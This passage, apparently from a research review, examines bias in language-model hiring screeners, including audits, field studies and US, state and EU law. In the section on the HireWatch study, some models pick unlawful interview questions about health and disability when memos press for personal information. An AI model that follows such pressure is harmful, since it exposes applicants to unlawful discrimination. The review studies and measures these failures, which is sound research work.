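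Second, human raters compared the summaries without knowing who had written them. Even when the raters preferred the human version, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own text. This check was small, with three online raters for each comparison and 30 pairs per rater. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that better writing explains all of the models' preference for their own text.

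It is less clear that the models favour themselves in particular. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it preferred DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over the other two models' text by 12 to 16 points after the regression adjustment, but no preference between two models' texts was significant when human ratings were the standard. Much of the bias could therefore be a preference for the style that chatbots share. The study could have tested this by having GPT-4o compare human summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, but it did not. A shared style would also explain why Castleman and colleagues found no consistent self-preference, since models wrote all the resumes in their study.

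The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they added two small Llama models and took the majority vote. The table gives the remaining preference in percentage points. Its last column shows what would remain if the two added models voted at random.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote | Majority vote with two coin flips |
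|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

Coin flips would halve the preference because they would outvote the main model a quarter of the time, whatever it chose. If the main model picks its own text with probability $p$, the panel does so with probability

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,p+\tfrac{1}{4}\,(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,p$$

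More than half of the drop in bias from voting could therefore be random noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognising a good summary. The researchers report how far the bias fell but not whether the panel still chose good summaries.

It can be fair to reward clear writing when a job involves writing, but the program that produced it is not a qualification. An applicant would also gain less in practice than in the test, because the models saw only the summaries, while a full resume also includes the person's experience and skills. There is no reason to expect anti-bias training aimed at race and sex to remove this preference, and the preference could still affect groups unequally if some have less access to these tools.

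### How firmly is the unevenness established?

The most recent comparison of several traits, *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), gave 18 models a bank of 200 questions and asked them to select 25 for an interview. Fifty of the questions, such as those about a candidate's health or religion, were unlawful under US federal rules. When the models had only a job description, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's selections on average. When the researchers added a manager's memo, an internal policy or an insurer's demand that pressed for personal information, unlawful questions made up more than 40% of some models' selections. Random selection would have given 25%.

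Under this pressure, the models selected a typical question about disability or genetic information roughly three times as often as one about race or colour. This gap may not mean that the models protect some traits less than others, because the memos put more pressure on health. One asked about candidates' health, and another said that the insurer would not accept pre-existing conditions. A model that followed them would ask about disability even if it guarded every trait equally. The question bank also had 15 questions on disability and only three on race and colour, and the unlawful questions selected most often sounded practical, such as whether the candidate needed an accommodation. Newer models mostly avoided unlawful questions. Under the insurer's memo, 41.7% of GPT-4o mini's selections were unlawful, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5.4's.

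The evidence for uneven protection therefore comes mainly from Wang and colleagues and from Kamruzzaman and Kim, who tested disability alongside race and sex. Their results agree, which makes the contrast fairly credible. But both studies stated the traits outright and forced the models to choose, and some models in the larger study favoured disabled candidates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, still describes disability bias as underexamined.

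The finding on age is tentative until someone varies experience separately from age. The studies of education and self-preference do not test whether guardrails protect some groups better than others. A firmer answer would require a study in which one set of current models judges the same applications one at a time, with race, sex, age and disability each signalled as they would be on a real resume.

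## Do the findings carry over to real hiring?

The findings carry over only in part, because audits test a model, while employers use a larger system that includes one. The rest of that system could shrink, enlarge or reverse the small preferences for women and Black candidates that many audits found. Studies of hiring tools in actual use find disparities between groups, but no published field study appears to show a language model overcorrecting in actual hires.

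### What surrounds the model

Vendor software determines what information the model receives. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, runs every resume through a program that deletes the name, location and phone number and sorts the rest into skills, experience and education (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*). This prevents the model from favoring candidates because of their names, but it could still favor them because of other clues.

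The applicants differ too, because real people choose where to apply and whether to finish the process. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. 85% continued when the next step was only to confirm their interest, compared with 40% when they had to record answers to interview questions without a live interviewer. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording, so an employer could lose female applicants before any model had scored them.

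The cutoff is often set outside the model as well. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a platform where a language model interviews software engineers and grades their skills. To earn a "pass" label for one job, a candidate needed at least mid-level grades in three technical skills and in soft skills, two years of experience, and a score of 70% from cheating-detection software. A different rule applied to the same grades would pass different people.

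Finally, recruiters and managers make later decisions, and their effects multiply with the model's. If $R$ is Black candidates' pass rate at one stage divided by White candidates' pass rate at that stage, then

$$R_{\text{hired}} = R_{\text{model}} \times R_{\text{recruiter}} \times R_{\text{manager}}$$

Suppose a model passes 51% of Black applicants and 50% of White ones, so $R_{\text{model}}$ is 1.02. Recruiters then treat the remaining candidates as the large employers in Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment treated applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.92. If managers treat everyone alike, the overall ratio is 1.02 × 0.92, or about 0.94, so Black applicants end up at a disadvantage even though the model favoured them.

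### Four million applications to 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a hiring algorithm in use. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Instead of using a language model, the vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

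The study is therefore not direct evidence of how GPT or Claude would judge a resume, but it does show how a screening tool with a built-in safeguard against bias performed on real applicants. pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint meant to do this.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the tool looked acceptable by the four-fifths rule. They then calculated an impact ratio for each position and counted the positions where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

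| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

These positions attracted many applications. They received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. (A summary by the researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives these as shares of applicants. The paper's figure for Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.)

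If the tool had recommended Black applicants at these positions as often as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points. Both gaps are far larger than the one to three points found in most paired-resume audits, but they include any real difference in how the groups played the games.

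Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how much of the disparity was justified. They also didn't observe who was hired, and only about 40% of applicants had reported their race. The study did not compare the tool with what the same employers would have done without it, so it doesn't support Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias".

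### How pooling hides a disparity

A pooled audit combines applications for different jobs before comparing groups, while a position-level audit compares the groups within each job. Suppose a vendor screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants across one warehouse job and one finance job.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
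| Warehouse | 480 of 600 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 0.97 |

The finance model recommends Black applicants at only three fifths of the White rate, yet the pooled ratio is close to 1. The warehouse model does not favour Black applicants to make up for it. The disparity disappears because more of the Black applicants applied for the job where most people pass. In general, a group's pooled rate is

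$$S_g=\sum_j w_{gj}\,s_{gj}$$

where $s_{gj}$ is the group's pass rate for job $j$ and $w_{gj}$ is the share of the group's applications that go to that job. Pooling mixes the model's treatment of the group, $s$, with the group's own choices about where to apply, $w$. Opposite gaps in different jobs can also cancel out, as the gender gaps did in the PNAS study of model-written resumes.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the model for a warehouse job passes 80% of applicants from each group, and the model for a finance job passes 30%. A group that sends four fifths of its applications to the warehouse job and the rest to the finance job has a pooled pass rate of 70%. A group that sends only one fifth to the warehouse job has a pooled rate of 40%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.57, although each model passes both groups at the same rate.

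Position-level audits are noisier because each job has fewer applicants. Comparing every group with whichever group happened to do best at that position adds more noise. To account for this, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race and corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants, instead of 10.6%. An employer with a few small vacancies a year may have too little data for either kind of audit to be informative.

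### The same people rejected everywhere

A model that several employers share can also reject the same person repeatedly. About 10% of people who applied to four pymetrics positions received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before the risk of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These repeated rejections in real hiring are similar to those in Bone and colleagues' simulated choices, where nearly all the language models passed over certain candidates.

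It is unclear how much of the effect comes from employers sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with the Kline experiment, where rejections by different employers were close to independent. But Kline and colleagues used invented resumes of similar quality, so no applicant was much weaker than the others. Real applicants vary more in quality, and employers will tend to reject a weak one even if they all use different methods.

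### Eightfold's test of language models on real applicants

Anzenberg and colleagues tested language models on real applications and compared them with Match Score, a model sold by Eightfold, which employs all four authors and had a commercial interest in the result. They used roughly 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, in which the candidates had declared their gender, race or both. Nine language models and Match Score rated how well each candidate suited the job. The models received resumes without names or contact details, and the prompt instructed the language models not to judge anyone on protected attributes. A candidate counted as selected by a model if their score was at or above that model's median.

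The table gives the lowest impact ratio that any group received from each model. The last column uses groups defined by both race and gender.

| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score (Eightfold) | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
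| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Eight of the nine language models had a racial impact ratio below 0.8, and all nine did when the groups combined race and gender. Match Score's ratios stayed above 0.9 throughout. It was also better at predicting which candidates had reached an on-site interview or an offer. It scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the language models.

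The racial ratios mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and White applicants. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of White applicants, 65.9% of Black applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants. Its ratio of 0.774 compares the lowest of these rates with the highest. The ratio of Black to White selection rates was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models selected Black applicants slightly less often than White applicants, whereas GPT-4o had favoured Black candidates by 6.6 percentage points in Karvonen and Marks's test with a realistic prompt.

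These results don't contradict each other, because Karvonen and Marks changed only the name on a resume, while Eightfold removed the names and compared different people.

Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the language models, but their data can't separate bias from differences in qualifications. The ratios also pool many industries and levels of seniority, and the company acknowledges that it can't account for who applies to which jobs. Some ratios are imprecise. GPT-4o's racial ratio, for example, has a margin of error of 0.071, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.85. Chance alone will also make the lowest of seven groups look somewhat worse than it is.

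The comparison with Match Score is also uneven. Eightfold trained its product on hiring data, while the language models received only a general prompt. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they decided whom to advance, its measured accuracy would partly reflect its own influence on those decisions. The median cutoff also didn't make the models equally strict, because many candidates had tied scores. GPT-4o selected about 68% of applicants and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%, and a stricter cutoff tends to lower the impact ratio. An independent group would need to repeat the test, job by job and at equal selection rates, before an employer could rely on it to choose between products.

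### Do recruiters correct the model?

Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if that person notices a biased recommendation and doesn't follow it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this. They recruited 575 online participants in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by the 528 whose data were usable. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men. Four were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuited to the job.

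The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control how biased the recommendations were. They based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier, or on the reverse of those preferences. Participants had to choose three people, so they could not choose equal numbers from both groups. The table shows how often they chose both White candidates and only one from the other group.

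| Whom the recommendations favoured | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates, every time | 90% | 85% |
| White candidates, about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| The other group, about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| The other group, every time | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the recommendations almost exactly when the bias was moderate and slightly less closely when it was total, whichever group the recommendations favoured. If recruiters behave the same way, a model's preference for Black candidates would pass through human review as easily as a preference for White ones.

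The 90% figure is a share of decisions, not of the people chosen. If participants choose both White candidates in 90% of decisions and one of them in the rest, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each candidate from the other group has a 55% chance. The impact ratio is then 0.58, compared with about 1 when participants saw no recommendations.

Rating the recommendations as poor did little to stop participants from following them. For high-paid jobs, participants who gave poor ratings were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority when the recommendations always favoured the other group. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task seemed to make choices about 13 points less stereotyped in some conditions, but no individual comparison was significant.

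The experiment probably overstates how far a professional would follow a biased tool. Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates equally qualified, so a participant lost nothing by accepting the recommendation. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody had to work with the people they chose. The researchers also removed the 15% of decisions in which a participant chose the unsuited candidate, whom the tool never recommended. A test with unequally qualified candidates would show whether reviewers also follow a recommendation that favours the weaker one.

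Following a model can make sense when it provides useful information. In the first of two experiments by Aka and colleagues, some recruiters saw a language model's report on each candidate's interview, and others saw only the resume and a keyword score. Hiring managers then interviewed the people on both shortlists without knowing which shortlist each person came from. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 points with a standard error of 8.5. Two of the study's four authors work for the company that runs the platform.

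The second experiment illustrates how limited human review can be when there are thousands of applicants. The platform invited 25,536 people to the model's interview, and about a quarter completed it. Recruiters formally made every decision and could shortlist anyone, but in practice they did not consider the 19,133 people who had not completed the interview.

Reviewers may do better when they search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of recruiting on a real platform and found that human recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching alone. The lists tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. These findings don't conflict with the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, because its participants had only four minutes and usually saw the tool's recommendation alongside the resumes.

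### Evidence from language models in use

Of the field studies, the one by Avery and colleagues comes closest to the pattern in recent audits. A commercial tool and professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool uses RoBERTa, a language model older and much smaller than those behind chatbots, to extract features from the transcript. A second model, trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, turns these features into a score.

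The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 lower than men, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The tool also scored Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants 0.19 higher than White and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. Shortlists based on the tool's scores would contain over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates than the recruiters' shortlists.

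This tilt towards women and minority applicants isn't evidence of overcorrection. The applicants were different people giving different answers, so the women may have answered better. The tool read only the words, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants and could react to a voice or a face. Avery and colleagues also found that the tool's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job, any job or a senior job a year later. That counts against the idea that the tool rewarded irrelevant traits, although other employers' biases also affect those outcomes. The study did not compare the tool with and without a guardrail, and its results concern scores and shortlists, not hires.

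Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports on a much larger experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. A voice system interviewed some of them, but people assessed every applicant's interview and test results and made the hiring decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a language model favours any group when it judges candidates.

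More direct evidence may come from *AI Integration in Hiring*, a registered randomised experiment that began in July 2026 and is due to end in May 2027. It collects resume scores from human and AI evaluators and tracks the performance of the people hired.

Even a good trial would struggle to detect a small tilt in actual hires. Suppose that a model passes 51% of one group and 50% of another, that later stages treat both groups alike, and that employers hire 2% of the second group's applicants. They would then hire 2.04% of the first group's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, a study would need

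$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.0004^2} \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

applicants from each group. Detecting the same tilt at the screening stage, where the rates are 51% and 50%, would take about 39,000 from each. A trial could need fewer still if it ran the same real applications through the model under different names, then followed the originals through the employer's normal process.

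## Is a disparity in favour of disadvantaged groups unlawful or unfair?

Under US law, preferring Black or female applicants because of their race or sex is generally as unlawful as preferring White or male ones. The main exception is a narrow class of formal affirmative action plans. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a preference that a language model learned in training and that the employer neither chose nor knew about. Whether such a preference is unfair is less settled, but the best arguments for helping disadvantaged groups support a deliberate policy much better than a preference that arose by accident in training.

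### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. Title VII allows two kinds of claim.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) protects "any individual", without distinguishing between majorities and minorities. An applicant can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. The employer cannot excuse intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

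Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but screen out one group more than another. It goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). According to Justia, Black workers at a power plant challenged a rule that required a high school diploma or a pass on intelligence tests, neither of which was meant to measure the ability to learn a particular job. This kind of claim does not require intent, and it has three steps:

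1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), stresses that these provisions protect qualified workers of all backgrounds. Burrows argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Raising a candidate's score because of their name fails that test, regardless of which group benefits.

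One model could lead to both kinds of claim if it favours Black names but also rewards a certificate that fewer Black applicants hold. A White applicant could challenge the preference for Black names, and Black applicants could challenge the use of the certificate if the job does not require it. The employer could not easily defend the preference as a remedy for the certificate's effect. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have been unlawful.

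### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used an aptitude test to refer people to employers, and it could report each score as a percentile within the person's own racial or ethnic group. If one group's average was 0.8 standard deviations below another's, a raw score at the 50th percentile in the higher-scoring group could be at the 79th in the lower-scoring group. A National Academies committee recommended continuing the score adjustments for technical and social reasons. But critics had argued since 1986 that the method discriminated by race, according to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline based on a 1994 review.

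The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers and others it covers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when they select or refer applicants. An employer who added five points to every woman's AI score would come closest to the practice Congress meant to ban. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a model's rating of a resume is an "employment related test", a term the provision does not define.

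The ban is harder to apply to a preference that comes from training. Post-training changes the model before any applicant has a score, so there is no original result to alter. Also, the developer usually trains the model, while the employer selects the applicants. But a model that gives a resume more points under a Black name has much the same effect as the old percentile tables, and employers could easily evade the ban if it didn't cover adjustments built into a model.

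The ban might even apply to correcting such a disparity. Karvonen and Marks's method finds the signal for race inside a model and moves it to a neutral value. In a model that favours Black candidates, this lowers their scores relative to those of White candidates. The method is meant to make scores independent of race, but it has to use race to do so. According to the Portland State outline, the ban covers adjustments made after the fact solely to eliminate adverse impact, and group membership may be used if this makes a test more accurate without increasing adverse impact. That would help someone defend the method, but it is a scholarly interpretation, not a court ruling.

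### Ames v. Ohio

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. The agency gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority.

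In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down this extra requirement. It held that the standard for proving disparate treatment does not depend on whether the person belongs to a majority group (FindLaw, 2025). The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames.

Ames removes an obstacle that courts in some parts of the country had imposed on White or male applicants. These applicants must still show that race or sex affected the decision, and few will ever see the model's scores for other applicants, which could serve as evidence.

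Justice Thomas's concurrence adds that who counts as the majority depends on the population. For example, women are the majority in nursing but the minority in construction. This matters for models that favour women in some occupations and men in others. After Ames, a court does not have to decide which sex is the majority before it hears the claim.

### What no court has decided

The legal risk probably depends on where a preference comes from and what the employer knows about it.

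| Source of the preference | Main argument that it is unlawful | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| The employer instructs the model to favour women | The employer intends to treat the sexes differently | Whether the 1991 ban applies as well |
| The employer adds points or lowers the cutoff for one group | The 1991 ban describes this conduct | Whether a resume rating is an employment test |
| Training produces the preference and the employer does not know | The applicant lost because of race or sex | Whose intent counts, if anyone's |
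| An audit reveals the preference and the employer keeps using the model | The employer now knowingly relies on it | Whether knowledge is enough to show intent |

The third case is probably the most common. The opinion in Ames describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, but in this case it may be that nobody at the employer intended to discriminate. The counterargument is that an employer who delegates a decision should be responsible for how it is made, as it would be for a biased recruiter.

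A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. An employer would struggle to show that favouring certain names is necessary for its business, and deleting the names is an obvious alternative. But the applicant would first have to show that the model caused a disparity among real applicants, and an advantage of one percentage point could easily be masked by other differences between the groups.

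An employer might try to defend the preference as affirmative action. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes that two Supreme Court decisions, Weber (1979) and Johnson (1987), still allow some voluntary plans, although the EEOC has rescinded its guidance on them. That guidance required a plan to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, and not to harm other people's rights unnecessarily. In Johnson, the Court approved a county agency's plan that treated sex as one factor in a promotion. A preference that comes with a purchased model is not a plan, because nobody adopted it to address a particular imbalance and it has no end date.

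### Mobley v. Workday

The most important lawsuit over AI hiring tools is Mobley v. Workday, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after companies that used Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). The proposed classes now allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The case is mainly about harm to disadvantaged groups, but its rulings on who is responsible for a model's decisions would matter just as much to a White or male applicant.

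Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers that use it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports. Workday then asked for an immediate appeal on the age claims, and Lin refused the request in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

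A ruling in June 2026 let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor can be directly liable for what it does in California on an employer's behalf, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. Lin also dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim, but only because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the hiring firm is legally exposed and the vendor is not, but the California ruling suggests that both may be.

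On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court not to certify the proposed classes and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says employers made all the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people in the age group. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

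### Federal enforcement

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, but the federal government now largely opposes it. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The office argued that liability should require a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, require proof that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and make the applicant identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer. Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

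The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind its selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency also voted that day to stop requiring large companies to submit yearly data on their workers' race and sex, as it had since 1966. Without that data, discrimination in either direction will be harder to notice.

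Applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, so an employer who stops checking for disparities because the EEOC has lost interest could face a lawsuit. The law firm Ogletree points out that employers may also have lost some protection, because the guidelines had provided a safe harbour for those who validated their tests.

### City, state and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the law's enforcement. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination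 claims.

California's Civil Rights Council has explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems since October 2025. Under its rules, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how good the testing was. The rules protect men and White applicants as well as women and minorities.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law addressed the direction of a disparity more directly than most such laws, because its definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This exception would probably not cover a screening tool that gives higher scores to candidates from disadvantaged groups, since scoring candidates differently does not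 widen the pool. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk, so they require conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring, as Gao and colleagues note. These include systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027. Employers in Colorado and the EU should check the current text, because the original dates are not reliable.

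### What an impact-ratio audit can reveal

The audit in New York compares every group with the most-selected one, so it can show a disadvantage for men or White applicants as well as for women or minorities. But the ratio is insensitive to small preferences unless the employer is very selective. If the favoured group's pass rate is $P$ and the gap is $g$, both in percentage points, then

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{P-g}{P}<0.8 \quad\text{only if}\quad P<5g$$

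The median race gap among the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit was 0.61 percentage points in favour of Black-coded names. A gap of that size would push the ratio of the two groups' pass rates below 0.8 only if fewer than about 3% of the favoured group passed. Even the largest race gap, 3.01 points, would do so only if fewer than about 15% passed. New York's law requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum.

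Overcorrection can also improve the ratio. Suppose a model advances 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70, because the men in the pool have more of the required experience. If the vendor adds a bonus for women that raises their rate to 24%, the ratio improves to 0.80, although the model now treats equally qualified men and women differently. The Office of Legal Counsel had a similar concern about the EEOC's guidelines, which it said "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". This is a good reason not to rely on the ratio alone, but it does not show that employers should stop looking at outcomes, because the same low ratio could come from a requirement unrelated to the job.

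The New York audit does not require a paired-resume test or results from before a guardrail was added, so it cannot identify overcorrection. It also does not cover age or disability, and if it pools results across jobs, it can miss disparities within individual jobs.

### The case for indifference

One ethical position is that a screener should give the same answer whatever group an applicant belongs to. Gao and colleagues take this view and conclude that neither the older preference for White-coded names nor its reversal is fair.

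The best argument for indifference to names is that a White man rejected because of his name has usually done nothing to cause other applicants' disadvantages, and he may have had fewer advantages than the person who replaces him. For example, the models in Chupilkin's study gave some of their lowest ratings to White men without degrees. Indifference is also easier to check than compensation, because an auditor can test whether changing the name changes the answer without estimating how much discrimination each applicant has faced.

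A weakness of this position is that a Black applicant may have needed more skill than a White applicant to get the same job title. A screener that ignores race then perpetuates the earlier unfairness. However, race is only a rough indicator of what a particular person experienced, and better evidence of skill, such as a work sample, would address the problem more directly.

### Could a tilt offset discrimination elsewhere?

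The opposing view is that fairness depends on the whole hiring process and the labour market around it. If recruiters later favour White applicants, Black applicants remain at a disadvantage even when the model is neutral, and a small preference in the model could bring the final outcome closer to equality. Supporters can also argue that racial discrimination does more harm to Black applicants. A Black applicant who loses one interview because of race is more likely than a White applicant to lose others for the same reason, so the losses accumulate. Bloomberg Law's *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025) interprets Ames as treating discrimination against majority and minority groups as equally bad, but acknowledges that this is discouraging to people who see discrimination against minorities as the more widespread problem.

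This argument holds only if the disparity matches the discrimination it is supposed to offset, and the evidence suggests that it does not. Human employers already slightly favour women and penalise disabled candidates most, yet the post-trained models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study favoured women most and also penalised disabled candidates.

A single adjustment would also fit individual employers poorly, because some discriminate more than others. In the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, large employers contacted Black applicants 0.92 times as often as White ones. To offset that, a model would have to advance Black applicants about 1.09 times as often as White ones. But discrimination was concentrated in a minority of firms. The same model would give Black applicants a 9% advantage at a firm that treats everyone equally, and would raise the ratio only to 0.87 at a firm where it is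 0.80.

Models also differ in how much they compensate applicants for disadvantage, so an applicant's treatment would depend on which product the employer bought. An update could remove the preference or reverse it. If many employers use models with the same preference, the applicants it works against will also lose out repeatedly, which weakens the argument that losses accumulate only for disadvantaged groups.

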